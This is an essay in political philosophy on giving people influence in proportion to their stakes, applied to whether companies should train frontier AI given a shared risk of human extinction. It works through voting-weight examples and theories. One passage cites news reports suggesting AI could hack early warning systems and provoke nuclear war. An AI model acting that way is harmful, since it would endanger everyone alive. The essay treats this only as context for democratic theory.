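# Influence in Proportion to Stakes, and the Equal Stake in Human Extinction from AI

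## What it means to give people a say in proportion to their stakes

The proportionality principle in democratic theory holds that each person's power over a decision should be in proportion to her stake, meaning how much the choice between the options affects her interests. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed it in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) as a replacement for the more familiar idea that democracy means equal power for everyone.

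Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day and their development, is a hard case for the principle that people should have influence in proportion to their stakes. Suppose a company has to decide whether to train a system more capable than any before it. Some researchers think such a system could kill everyone. If they are right, the decision exposes everyone alive to the same danger of death, but almost all its other effects differ from person to person. Profits go to the company's owners, job losses fall on people whose work the system can do, and an accident short of extinction may harm some countries and not others. Should the principle give everyone an equal say because they face the same danger of death, or an unequal say because their other stakes differ?

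### Stakes, votes and influence

For example, a village of ten households might have to decide whether to build a road. The road would save a household on the hill three hours of walking a week. It would cut off a household by the river from its fields, and that household would lose ten hours a week to the detour. The other eight would each save half an hour a week. This is a collective decision because the same outcome will apply to all ten households.

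A household's stake is how much difference the choice makes to it: three hours for the hill, ten for the river, and half an hour for each of the rest. Hours stand in here for a person's interests in a broad sense, meaning how well her life goes, which is what Brighouse and Fleurbaey have in mind. They add that feeling strongly about an issue does not normally earn anyone extra power, so a villager does not have a bigger stake just because she detests roads. People often know roughly how much a matter concerns someone without knowing which option she prefers, so there is still something to vote on after the stakes are known.

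A person's stake depends on which two options are being compared. Suppose the village could also build the road with a footbridge that gives the river household its path back. Between "no road" and "road with footbridge", the river household has nothing at stake, while the hill household still has its three hours. Between "road" and "road with footbridge", the river household has its path at stake and the hill household has nothing. Averaging these into one general stake in the road question would get both comparisons wrong.

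With one vote per household, the road wins nine to one. If each household instead has a voting weight, the number of votes its ballot counts for, equal to its stake, the road gets 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 7 votes and loses to the river household's 10. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, write the weight as a share of the total stakes. This gives the river household 10/17 of the vote, or about 59 percent, the hill household about 18 percent, and each of the others about 3 percent.

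A voter's share of the votes can differ from their power over the result. With 59 percent of the votes, the river household gets its way whatever the other nine do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the opposite case, in which a voter with one vote has no power against three voters with two votes each. Any two of those three have a majority, with four of the seven votes, while one of them and the single-vote voter together have only three. They conclude that voting weights, rather than power, should be proportional to stakes. They add that the difference between weight and power hardly matters in a large electorate, which seems right for a vote among billions.

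Influence includes any way a person can affect an outcome, not only voting. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, also list speaking at a council meeting, marching in a protest and belonging to a union, along with a passive kind, where the law requires a decision maker to review how the decision affects people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want formal power, such as votes and vetoes, to be proportional to stakes, along with influence that comes from charisma, manipulation, threats, bribes or the power of a large organization. They set no limit on influence gained by persuading others with good reasons, since the listeners have made the view their own. Nobody can measure charisma and subtract it from a person's votes, so in practice Brighouse and Fleurbaey would curb the kinds of influence that don't rest on good reasons as far as possible and apply the principle to formal power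 alone. Experts get no extra votes for their expertise, but they can still try to persuade others.

### Who has a say at all

The proportionality principle is related to the older and simpler all-affected principle, which holds that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Fung and Gray note an ancestor in the law code of the emperor Justinian, a maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. They credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he immediately raised worries about it. He repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that people in the friend's country should vote in United States elections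 because those elections mattered so much there.

The related all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey the resulting law. That fits national elections well enough, but it does little for a farmer in Kenya whom an American company's training run might kill, because the company's decision doesn't require her to obey anything. If she has a claim to a say, it comes from how the decision affects her.

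Angell and Huseby list three readings of the principle, and the choice among them makes a great difference to who gets a say. The principle might cover the people a decision actually affects, those it probably affects, or those it possibly affects.

In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that it makes no sense to give a vote to everyone a decision actually affects, because the list of voters is needed before the vote but depends on its result. Lagerspetz (2015) retells the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. In the village road example, if the village votes the road down, nothing changes for anyone, so the decision affected nobody and nobody should have voted. If the village votes for the road, the decision affects all ten households, so all ten should have voted. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected"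 reading against this argument.

A natural fallback is to give a say to everyone a decision will probably affect. Lagerspetz's working version includes competent adults whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, similarly proposes that the electorate include everyone who would be affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions within the state's legal authority and capacity. This reading is much more usable, but it doesn't completely escape the circularity if judging who will probably be affected means predicting the vote, because the result depends on who votes.

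Goodin took the third reading and accepted its implications. A dollar or an hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to any other, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. In principle, he wrote, we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He granted that this was impractical and suggested looking for workable approximations. Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle so they could decide where to draw the boundaries of an electorate, and Goodin's version sets no boundaries.

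Suppose a company trains a frontier AI system and no catastrophe follows. On the "actually" reading, the danger of extinction gave nobody a claim to a say, because it never materialized, and only the people who got rich or lost their jobs should have voted. If the catastrophe does follow, nobody is left to object to having been excluded. The "probably" reading also has trouble if it requires harm to be more likely than not, since a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone would give nobody a say. A sensible solution is to count exposure to the risk as an effect in itself. Lagerspetz observes that writers on the principle already do this when they use the added risk from a nuclear reactor as a standard example. Once exposure counts, the "probably" and "possibly" readings agree that the decision affects everyone alive, so Goodin's conclusion looks fairly reasonable here, though it looks absurd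 for a village road.

Writers differ on whose decisions the principle covers. Dahl's formula and Goodin's are about governments, but a company usually decides for itself whether to train a model. Most of the writers whom Fung and Gray collect extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. Fung and Gray open with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, improving the climate in some countries and worsening it in others, without asking any of them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and apply their principle to every decision, from scratching one's nose to pushing the nuclear button. The wider scope looks right for extinction risk from AI, since it would be strange if the principle did not cover a danger to everyone's life because a private firm had created it.

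### From whether to how much

The claim that everyone should have some say over frontier AI leaves open how large each person's say should be. The all-affected principle is compatible with several answers, two of which Fung and Gray describe. One gives an equal vote to everyone whom the decision affects beyond some threshold. The other makes each person's influence proportional to how much the decision affects them. Angell and Huseby defend the proportional answer. They report that some theorists think the all-affected principle permits weighted votes and others think it requires them, and that they know of nobody who thinks it forbids them.

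Goodin shows that one can be radical about who gets a say and conventional about how much say each person gets. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues for extending the vote to distant foreigners whose dealings with a state are frequent and deep enough. He notes that each citizen gets one vote on every law, even though some laws matter far more to her than others, and he is inclined to keep that rule for the larger electorate.

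The flat vote runs into trouble, though, when the electorate is very large. Suppose an issue matters to a thousand people, but a million outsiders vote on it too. Goodin's view, as Lagerspetz reports it, is that this does no harm, because the outsiders have nothing at stake and so vote at random and cancel out. But a million random votes almost never split exactly in half. The gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 (the square root of a million). If the people with something at stake divide 600 to 400, their margin of 200 is small compared with that gap, and the side they prefer wins only about 58 percent of the time. Lagerspetz also doubts that the outsiders would vote at random, since real voters act on trivial interests, mistaken ones and old prejudices, and votes based on a shared prejudice do not cancel out.

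Proportional weights deal with this because an outsider with almost no stake has almost no vote. They also remove the need to decide separately who belongs in the electorate, since the proportionality principle gives some power to everyone with a stake and none to anyone without one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that all elections so far have used unequal weights, typically one for every member and zero for everybody else. They see nothing wrong with equal votes in a national election, where it is reasonable to assume that stakes are roughly equal, because their principle then recommends equal votes.

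### The danger everyone shares

Extinction from frontier AI means that every human being dies because of something AI systems do or help people do. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer science professor suggests that AI could hack early warning systems and so lead people to start a nuclear war. The News International's *AI's dark side* (2026) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of American laboratories, signed a statement asking governments to treat the risk as urgently as pandemics or nuclear war. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reports that people in the industry say extinction could happen within the decade. Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity* cites Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, who wants a moratorium on training the most advanced models, and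 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, who calls the race between companies suicidal. It also cites Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, who thinks that people can keep control with suitable rules. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic makes a complaint that theorists of affected interests would recognize, that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

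People have different financial stakes in whether a company trains an AI system. An investor may own shares in the company, a worker may do a job that the system would do more cheaply, and a farmer may grow the same crop and sell it at much the same price either way. But all three would die if the system killed everyone.

One answer to the puzzle is that the two people should have an equal say. Each stands to lose her life, which matters much more than a dividend or a job, so their stakes are nearly equal and their votes should be too. The arithmetic supports this as long as the shared stake is large, because adding the same large amount to two unequal stakes brings the ratio between them closer to one.

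The other answer is that the worker and the investor should have a bigger say than the farmer. All three face the same danger, so it can't be a reason to give any of them more votes. The gains and losses that differ between them are real, and the worker's may be close to certain. The risk of death is small compared with losing a livelihood if it is one in a million, but not if it is one in ten. Much of the disagreement between the two answers therefore depends on how probable extinction is, which is disputed, and on whether a shared danger and a private gain belong in the same vote.

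The second answer awkwardly gives more votes on whether to run the risk to the investor, who has the most to gain from running it. Lagerspetz's view would avoid this, since he thinks it obvious that only harms, never benefits, can give anyone a right to take part. The investor would then get no extra votes for her hoped-for profits, and the worker would keep her claim. But the hill household, which only stood to gain from the road, would lose its vote on the road, unless going without a benefit counts as a harm. In that case, the investor would again get extra votes for her hoped-for profits.

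## The case for and against influence in proportion to stakes

The worker and the investor can claim a bigger say than the farmer only if voting power should be proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three arguments that it should. They think proportional power shows people equal respect, gives them more control over their own lives and, under certain assumptions, produces the best outcome.

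### Respect and control over one's own life

Defenders of one person, one vote usually argue that people who share institutions owe each other equal consideration, and so should have equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the premise, but think the conclusion follows when people have roughly equal stakes and fails when their stakes are blatantly unequal. If every resident of a town gets one vote on whether to build wheelchair ramps, people who would save a few dollars in tax can outvote the few who can't get into the library without them. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give ramps as a real example of the problem, along with mask rules for people with weak immune systems and public transit for people who can't afford cars. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, equal votes are disrespectful in such cases because they subject people to the will of others whom the matter hardly concerns.

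They add that a system can respect everyone equally without respecting anyone much. For example, a national vote on each village's local affairs would treat all villages alike, but letting each village run its own affairs would show them all more respect.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a different kind of unequal voting, in which educated people would get extra votes because he thought they would judge better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject it because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Under their own principle, a wheelchair user gets extra weight in a town vote on ramps, whatever her education, but not in a vote on streetlights.

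Brighouse and Fleurbaey's second argument concerns autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. When a decision concerns only one person, she has the most autonomy if she makes it herself. They extend this to shared decisions by giving more power to the people with more at stake. If everyone had equal power over every decision, including where each person lives, they would all have equal autonomy but very little of it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey justify individual rights in the same way. Nobody else has a stake in a person's thoughts or physical safety, so nobody else should have power over them.

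Rights don't follow from proportionality quite so easily, though. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of someone who is deeply in love with a person who chooses to marry somebody else. The rejected suitor has a great deal at stake, but it would be absurd to give him a vote on the wedding. Christiano (2024) defends proportionality in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, and answers that some interests are protected, so that people may choose friends and partners, and perhaps settle questions of conscience, without anyone's permission. That seems right, but at least some rights then limit what stakes can entitle people to, so they have to be added to the principle rather than derived from it.

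A vote may also give its holder little control. Bengtson (2022), in *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's argument that when a group decides something for all its members, each member gains a tiny share of control over many other people's lives and loses a large share of control over her own. This is a strong objection to the claim that an equal vote in a large electorate makes people autonomous. It is weaker when one person holds most of the voting weight on the matter that concerns her most. But if a decision threatens eight billion people about equally, proportional weights give the farmer roughly one eight-billionth of the vote. She then controls almost nothing, so the case for including her has to rest mainly on respect or better outcomes.

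### The theorem on weighted majorities

The argument from outcomes relies on a theorem about votes between two options, x and y. It uses three quantities:

- Iᵢ(x) measures how well person i's interests fare under option x.
- f is a function that turns this measure into the value that society places on it. It rises as a person's interests fare better, but by less and less (mathematicians call such a function concave), so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.
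- |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))| is person i's voting weight. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever option it favors.

Suppose f is the square root. A person whose interests are at 4 under one option and 9 under the other has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. A person whose interests are at 81 and 100 also has a weight of 10 − 9 = 1, so a difference of 5 for the first person counts as much as a difference of 19 for the second. If f leaves the numbers unchanged, every unit counts the same, as every hour did in the vote on the village road.

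The theorem is that if everyone votes for the option that better serves her interests, x beats y exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all people is larger than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). Prioritarianism, the view that society should maximize such a sum, is named for the priority it gives to the worse off.

To prove this, let dᵢ = f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)). Because f is strictly increasing, person i votes for x if dᵢ is positive and for y if it is negative, with weight |dᵢ|. The weighted vote for x is then the sum of the positive dᵢ, and the weighted vote for y is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The first minus the second is the sum of all the dᵢ, which is the total for x minus the total for y. So x wins exactly when its total is larger.

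Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this is a simple result. One useful consequence is that weighted majorities cannot form a cycle in which every option loses to another, as ordinary majorities can. Suppose three people have to choose between a park, a pool and a library, which would benefit them as follows.

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 3 |
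| Total | 11 | 3 | 4 |

With one vote each, the park beats the pool, the pool beats the library, and the library beats the park, all by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it leaves the group without a winner. With votes weighted by the difference in benefit, the park beats the pool by 10 to 2 and the library by 10 to 3, and the library beats the pool by 3 to 2. The equal vote between the library and the park went wrong because Ben and Cara, with 3 at stake between them, outvoted Ann, who had 10. Any cycle of majorities must include at least one step where the majority has less at stake than the minority, since the total benefit can't rise at every step and end up where it started.

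The theorem's guarantee of the best outcome assumes that people vote for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say voters who care about the common good will do no harm, because they reinforce the weighted majority for the better option. Factual mistakes are a bigger problem, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that well-organized public discussion will correct many of them. Where reasonably informed people still disagree about the facts, Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing objectionable in letting each vote on her own beliefs. The guarantee then fails, since some of those beliefs will be false.

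### One person, one vote as a special case

When everyone has the same stake, the weighted vote becomes one person, one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that existing practice fits this view of the equal vote better than it fits a basic commitment to equal power. If democracy meant equal power, everyone in the world should vote on every important decision, and it would make no sense for a town to elect its own council. Towns and regions make sense as separate electorates because their residents have most at stake in what happens there. Brighouse and Fleurbaey believe that the principle of proportional influence also calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

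Equal votes can also produce results close to those of votes weighted by stakes when people with little at stake stay home. Suppose 60 percent of voters mildly favor a measure and 40 percent have strong reasons to oppose it. If the whole minority votes, the minority wins as long as fewer than two-thirds of the majority turn out. But such low turnout isn't guaranteed, and campaigns exist partly to prevent it.

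### Three voters and three proposals

Angell and Huseby defend proportional weights with an example in which voters A, B and C decide on proposals X, Y and Z. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who favors it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Angell and Huseby give no figures, but stakes of 10 and 2 fit their description.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, 10 | no, 2 | no, 2 |
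| B | no, 2 | yes, 10 | no, 2 |
| C | no, 2 | no, 2 | yes, 10 |
| One vote each | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 |
| Weighted votes | passes 10–4 | passes 10–4 | passes 10–4 |

Every proposal fails under equal votes but passes under weighted votes. If all three pass, each voter gains 10 and loses 4, so equal votes reject a set of proposals that all three voters prefer to none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey list this among the standard puzzles of majority rule, as the paradox of the referenda.

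The example depends on the most affected voter having more at stake than the other two combined. If each opponent had 6 at stake instead of 2, each proposal would rightly fail by 10 to 12 even with weights, because passing all three would leave everyone 2 worse off. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that many real cases will not work out as neatly as their table, but they claim that proportional weights always improve people's chances of getting their way on what affects them most. They don't want to maximize total autonomy, though, because that could justify taking the vote from some people to increase the autonomy of many others.

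They also consider the alternatives. Giving people less say the more a decision affects them sounds perverse. Giving everyone an equal say is common practice, but they think it also sounds wrong once someone spells out that people whose lives the decision would ruin get the same say as people whose lives it would improve imperceptibly.

### Weighting votes in other ways

Angell and Huseby set each person's weight separately for each decision, so her weight on other decisions makes no difference. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, propose that each person should have the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's f allows a third rule, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off.

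The rules can disagree. Suppose Dina and Emil want opposite outcomes from a decision. Dina would go from 100 to 90 if she lost, and Emil would go from 9 to 4 if he lost. Over all the decisions that affect them, Dina has a total of 100 at stake and Emil has 25. Under the equal-total rule, each has one vote in total and spreads it across those decisions in proportion to their stakes. The function f is again the square root.

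| Rule | Dina's weight | Emil's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision separately (Angell and Huseby) | 10 | 5 |
| Equal total for everyone (Goodin and Tanasoca) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| More weight for the worse off (Brighouse and Fleurbaey) | 0.51 | 1 |

Dina wins under the first rule, and Emil wins under the other two. He wins under the equal-total rule because Dina has to spread her vote over more concerns, and he would win even if he were richer than Dina. He wins under the last rule because he is badly off.

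Goodin and Tanasoca came to their rule by asking why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in one election. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015), a blog post about their paper, gives the example of a law that let Texans living in Pennsylvania vote in both states while native Pennsylvanians voted in one, which most people would find unfair. Goodin and Tanasoca accept that someone with property in both Australia and the United States should vote in both places, but only if her fractions of a vote add up to the same total as everyone else's. They argue that giving people more votes because they have more interests would conflict with the commitment to equality that makes democracy attractive.

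Angell and Huseby reply that the commitment to equality is compelling only when stakes are equal. They also accuse Goodin and Tanasoca of caring about how voting power is distributed regardless of how it affects people's lives. Goodin and Tanasoca want everyone to have the same total power over the world, so a vote in a powerful country uses up more of a person's share. Angell and Huseby imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians, so Australia's border rules come to matter equally to them. Under Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal, Albert would get the smaller vote on those rules, because France is more powerful than Sweden.

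This does look unfair, but Angell and Huseby assume for simplicity that Albert and Brita are affected only by their own states' decisions. If French decisions also affect people in Sweden, as a nuclear power's decisions may, Albert has had some say over Brita's life that she has never had over his. That imbalance would be real, though giving Albert a smaller vote in Australia would be an odd way to make up for it.

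Goodin and Tanasoca also compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to pay for. Angell and Huseby answer that voting power isn't scarce in the way money is, since a person loses nothing when somebody else votes on a matter that doesn't affect her. That is true when a matter affects only one of the two people, but when it affects both Dina and Emil, any weight Dina gains reduces Emil's share.

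Angell and Huseby raise two objections to giving the worse off extra weight. One is that it may not help them, because the weight is set without regard to how they will vote. A poor voter with a mistaken idea of justice may help elect a politician who makes him poorer, and so get even more weight at the next election, when he votes for her again. In reply, Brighouse and Fleurbaey can point to their hopes for public discussion. They also say that voting serves interests other than good outcomes, such as people's interest in being recognized as independent moral agents. The objection is weaker against Angell and Huseby's own rule, because they justify it by autonomy, and autonomous people are free to vote badly.

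Their other objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and the choice of f settles part of that disagreement before anyone votes. This seems right to me, but Angell and Huseby also settle some things in advance.

They exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. To explain why rich people would not dominate under their rule, they suggest that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. This resembles applying f to autonomy instead of welfare.

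They also claim that under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. The theorem's formula doesn't imply this. If one person falls from 100 to 49 and another from 100 to 99, the square root gives them weights of 3 and about 0.05.

### Equal votes from equal stakes overall

Christiano accepts the proportionality principle and uses it to defend the equal vote. He thinks people's stakes differ from one decision to the next, since one person cares about schools and another about farm policy, but are roughly equal over all the decisions a society makes together. Equal votes are therefore proportional to stakes overall. This resembles Goodin and Tanasoca's equal total, but they treat equality as basic, while Christiano derives it from an assumption about stakes, so his principle would give less power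 to someone who had much less at stake overall.

He has two arguments for the principle. First, people usually know their own interests best, have reason to look after them and can learn from their mistakes, so welfare improves when those with more at stake have more say. Second, if people's stakes are roughly equal in the long run, giving more say in each decision to whoever has more at stake in it will equalize their say over the world they live in.

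Christiano expects people with equal votes to adjust for unequal stakes themselves, by putting more effort into what matters to them and by trading votes (logrolling). In Angell and Huseby's example, A, B and C could agree to pass all three proposals, and each would gain 6. But if A and B agreed to pass only X and Y, they would each gain 8 and C would lose 4. Vote trading can therefore leave out people whom proportional weights would protect.

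Christiano's defense also depends on a long series of decisions over which gains and losses can even out. A decision on whether to train a dangerous AI system fits this condition poorly, because it could lead to human extinction, after which nobody would make any decisions. Even without a catastrophe, a worker who loses her livelihood may never face another collective decision that matters as much to her.

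Christiano observes that bargaining tends to give power to the wrong people, because whoever has less at stake can more easily walk away. An employer, for example, usually has more power over a contract than a worker who needs the job to live. In climate negotiations, the average Bangladeshi has more at stake than the average American, so proportionality would give Bangladesh more say, leaving aside the difference in population. His remedies for unequal bargaining at work include public education, unemployment insurance, unions and, in some cases, giving workers a vote in running the firm.

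### Whether unequal votes make unequal citizens

Many people would object to weighted votes even if the weights matched people's stakes. If one person's vote counts for one and her neighbor's for two, the neighbor seems to rank above her. Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny are relational egalitarians, who think justice requires people to relate to each other as equals, and both conclude that citizens should have equal votes. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, argues that people have an interest in being equal authors of their political community, and that this interest is part of what equal citizenship means.

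Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, replies that people whose votes differ because their stakes differ can still relate as equals in their moral, epistemic, social and empirical standing. His later article on baselines considers three versions of the objection. It compares one person, one vote with a system that differs only in giving the worst-off person one extra vote.

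On one version, unequal votes cause people to treat each other as superiors and inferiors. Bengtson answers that equal votes can do this too. If a white majority always votes together and a Black minority always loses, the minority may come to see themselves as inferiors and the majority may see themselves as superiors.

Other egalitarians say that unequal votes express contempt, whatever their effects. Bengtson agrees that extra votes for white people in a racist society would express contempt. But what a voting system expresses depends on its social context, and an extra vote for the person with the lowest standing hardly expresses contempt for anyone.

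Kolodny makes the stronger claim that having equal political power is part of relating as equals. Political decisions matter especially here because people cannot easily escape them, the state enforces them, and no higher authority can overrule them. Bengtson points out that even Peña-Rangel, who defends this view, allows a system that gives people more votes at some ages than at others, as long as everyone has equal power over a lifetime. If people can relate as equals under that system, then relating as equals does not require equal votes at every moment.

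These replies rebut the claim that any departure from equal votes creates a hierarchy, but they do less to defend a large departure than a tiny one, such as one extra vote among millions. Stake-based weights are easiest to accept when different people have the most weight on different issues, as A, B and C do. If the same people had the most at stake on issue after issue, they would hold more power year after year, and accurate weights would be little comfort to everyone else. Who gets the extra weight also matters, because giving it to an investor for having more money in a company could well make others feel inferior, while giving it to a wheelchair user is unlikely to.

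Bengtson and Nielsen (2026) argue in *Having enough of a say* that everyone needs enough of a say, but not necessarily an equal one. On this view, voting weights could differ as long as nobody's fell too low, though it is hard to know how much is enough when billions of people are voting.

### Knowing the stakes before the vote

Another objection is that if officials knew everyone's stakes, they could work out the best option and skip the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that officials still wouldn't know which option each person prefers. This works well for rough estimates, since officials may know that a dam will matter greatly to the people in a valley without knowing whether they would rather stay or take compensation and move. It works less well for the exact weights in the theorem. To calculate the difference between how someone fares under x and under y, officials ordinarily need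 both figures, and then they also know which is higher. The village clerk who measures the river household's detour at ten hours already knows how that household will vote. The vote therefore adds little information when the weights are exact. Rough weights leave the vote more useful, but the theorem then no longer guarantees the best outcome.

Rough weights also give power to whoever sets them. The village road lost by 7 votes to 10. If the clerk had measured the detour at six hours, the road would have won by 7 to 6, so he would have decided the matter without voting. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very difficult to collect the information their rule requires, and that collecting it might intrude on people's privacy.

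Officials already have some of this power, since somebody has to draw the boundaries of towns and electoral districts. But boundaries rarely change, and people can check them in advance, whereas proportional weights would need a new judgment for every decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to weight votes by moral competence unless there is a publicly defensible way to measure it, such as age for children. They could reasonably require the same for stakes, which would rule out many fine distinctions.

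In a vote on frontier AI, the official who set the weights would have enormous power, because the weights would depend on a single disputed estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose the farmer and the worker each have 40 good years left, and losing her job would be as bad for the worker as losing two of them. If the official puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, the worker's stake is about 50,000 times the farmer's, and the farmer has almost no say. If he puts it at one in ten, the worker has 6 years at stake and the farmer has 4.

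Goodin and Tanasoca's rule would need less from officials, because voters divide up their own totals. Posner and Weyl, in *Voting Squared*, agree that equal votes ignore how much people have at stake, but they think weighted voting also has serious flaws. They favor quadratic voting, in which people spend credits to cast more votes on what matters most to them. Letting voters show their own stakes takes power away from officials, but, as Angell and Huseby objected, it also gives someone with a great deal at stake overall the same starting total as someone with very little.

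## How to measure a person's stake in a decision

Turning the effects of a decision into a weight for each person requires choosing which effects count, what unit to measure them in, and what to compare them with. This is true whether officials set the weights or voters reveal them.

### Interests and feelings

Two neighbors might face the same chance of dying because of an AI system, while only one of them loses sleep over it. The danger entitles them to equal votes, because strong feelings don't earn extra ones. The anxious neighbor may still have slightly more at stake, but only because the decision makes her life worse by causing her months of lost sleep.

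Interests are harder to observe than feelings, and people disagree about what they are. Christiano, in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks well-being is objective, but because people disagree about its details, he would measure stakes by generic interests such as health, friendship, resources and education. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define interests by a theory of justice, since any other definition would sometimes make their principle work against justice. They say many such theories let a person's interests depend largely on her own view of what is good for her. This is a problem when people have adapted to bad circumstances, such as women who support rules that keep them subordinate, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave that case open.

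Angell and Huseby say a full measure would need to cover how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important each one is to her, and how much the decision affects it. They don't say how to combine these, but one obvious way is to multiply each interest's importance by how much the decision affects it, then add up the results. Suppose a translator rates her income at 5 and her pride in her work at 3, and a new AI system would take away 80 percent of the income and half of the pride. Her stake is 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5. Angell and Huseby point out that a decision can also reduce a person's autonomy by removing options she might have turned to later, so even a student with no plans to become a translator has a small stake.

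One person's 5 on a scale of stakes may not mean the same as another's. Hayden argues in *The False Promise of One Person, One Vote* that comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires a value judgment. He thinks the equal vote also rests on such a judgment, so every voting system has this problem, though stake-based weights make it more visible.

### Money, welfare and years of life

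Money looks like a neutral unit, since officials can ask people what they would pay for something or infer it from what they do pay. Economists use this method to value reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the US government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

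Willingness to pay may help a government decide how much to spend on safety, but it would make a bad voting weight. Suppose an investor would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, while a farmer who earns $2,000 a year could raise only $500. If votes were weighted this way, the investor's vote on whether to expose both of them to that risk would count 200 times as much as the farmer's. The farmer would have less say because she has less money, even though she cares no less about staying alive.

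The US government avoids this problem among Americans by using one figure for everybody. If every country used a figure based on its own residents' willingness to pay, the gap would reappear between an American and a Kenyan. The figure is also implausible for large risks. It implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk of death, and most people don't have that much.

Angell and Huseby point out that the strength of an interest need not match the amount of money at stake. If a billionaire stands to lose a fortune on one of many investments, and a small group of poor people stands to lose a site on which their traditional way of life depends, the group's interests may well be stronger.

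Measuring welfare instead of money corrects for at least some of this. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that equal percentage changes matter equally. On that assumption, a worker whose wealth falls from $20,000 to $10,000 loses as much welfare as an investor whose wealth falls from $20 million to $10 million, although the investor loses a thousand times as many dollars.

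Another option is to measure stakes in years of good life, the unit that put the worker's job and the farmer's life on one scale. If the investor, the worker and the farmer each have 40 good years left, each would lose 40 years by dying, whatever they earn. Whether everyone would lose equally by dying in an extinction is a further question, and years of life don't cover everything people care about. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a commenter pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Someone replied, agreeing but adding that people may want their parents to have happy lives too, which could be a reason to hurry.

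### Why stakes belong to pairs of options

Suppose a company could train a powerful system now, train it after a year of safety tests, or not train it at all. The figures below show how the company's founder and a farmer would fare, in years of good life compared with no training. The founder's figures include her risk of death. The farmer's only concern is the risk of death, which is 5 percent without the tests and 1 percent with them.

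| | No training | Train after tests | Train now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0 | +5 | +5.5 |
| Farmer | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | +4.6 | +3.5 |

The founder has a large stake in whether the company trains the system but a small one in whether it does the tests first. If each person gets one overall weight equal to the largest difference between any two options for her, the founder has 5.5 votes and the farmer 2 on every question. The founder can then skip the tests, gaining half a year while the farmer loses 1.6 years. If the weights instead depend on the two options being compared, the farmer wins the vote on the tests by 1.6 to 0.5, and the founder still wins the vote on whether to train at all.

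This is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options. Christiano's approach is closer to the single overall weight. For collective decisions, he defines a person's stakes as the range of her interests that the plausible outcomes could affect. That works well enough for his purpose of comparing people's stakes in a whole political system, but it would give the founder too much power over the tests.

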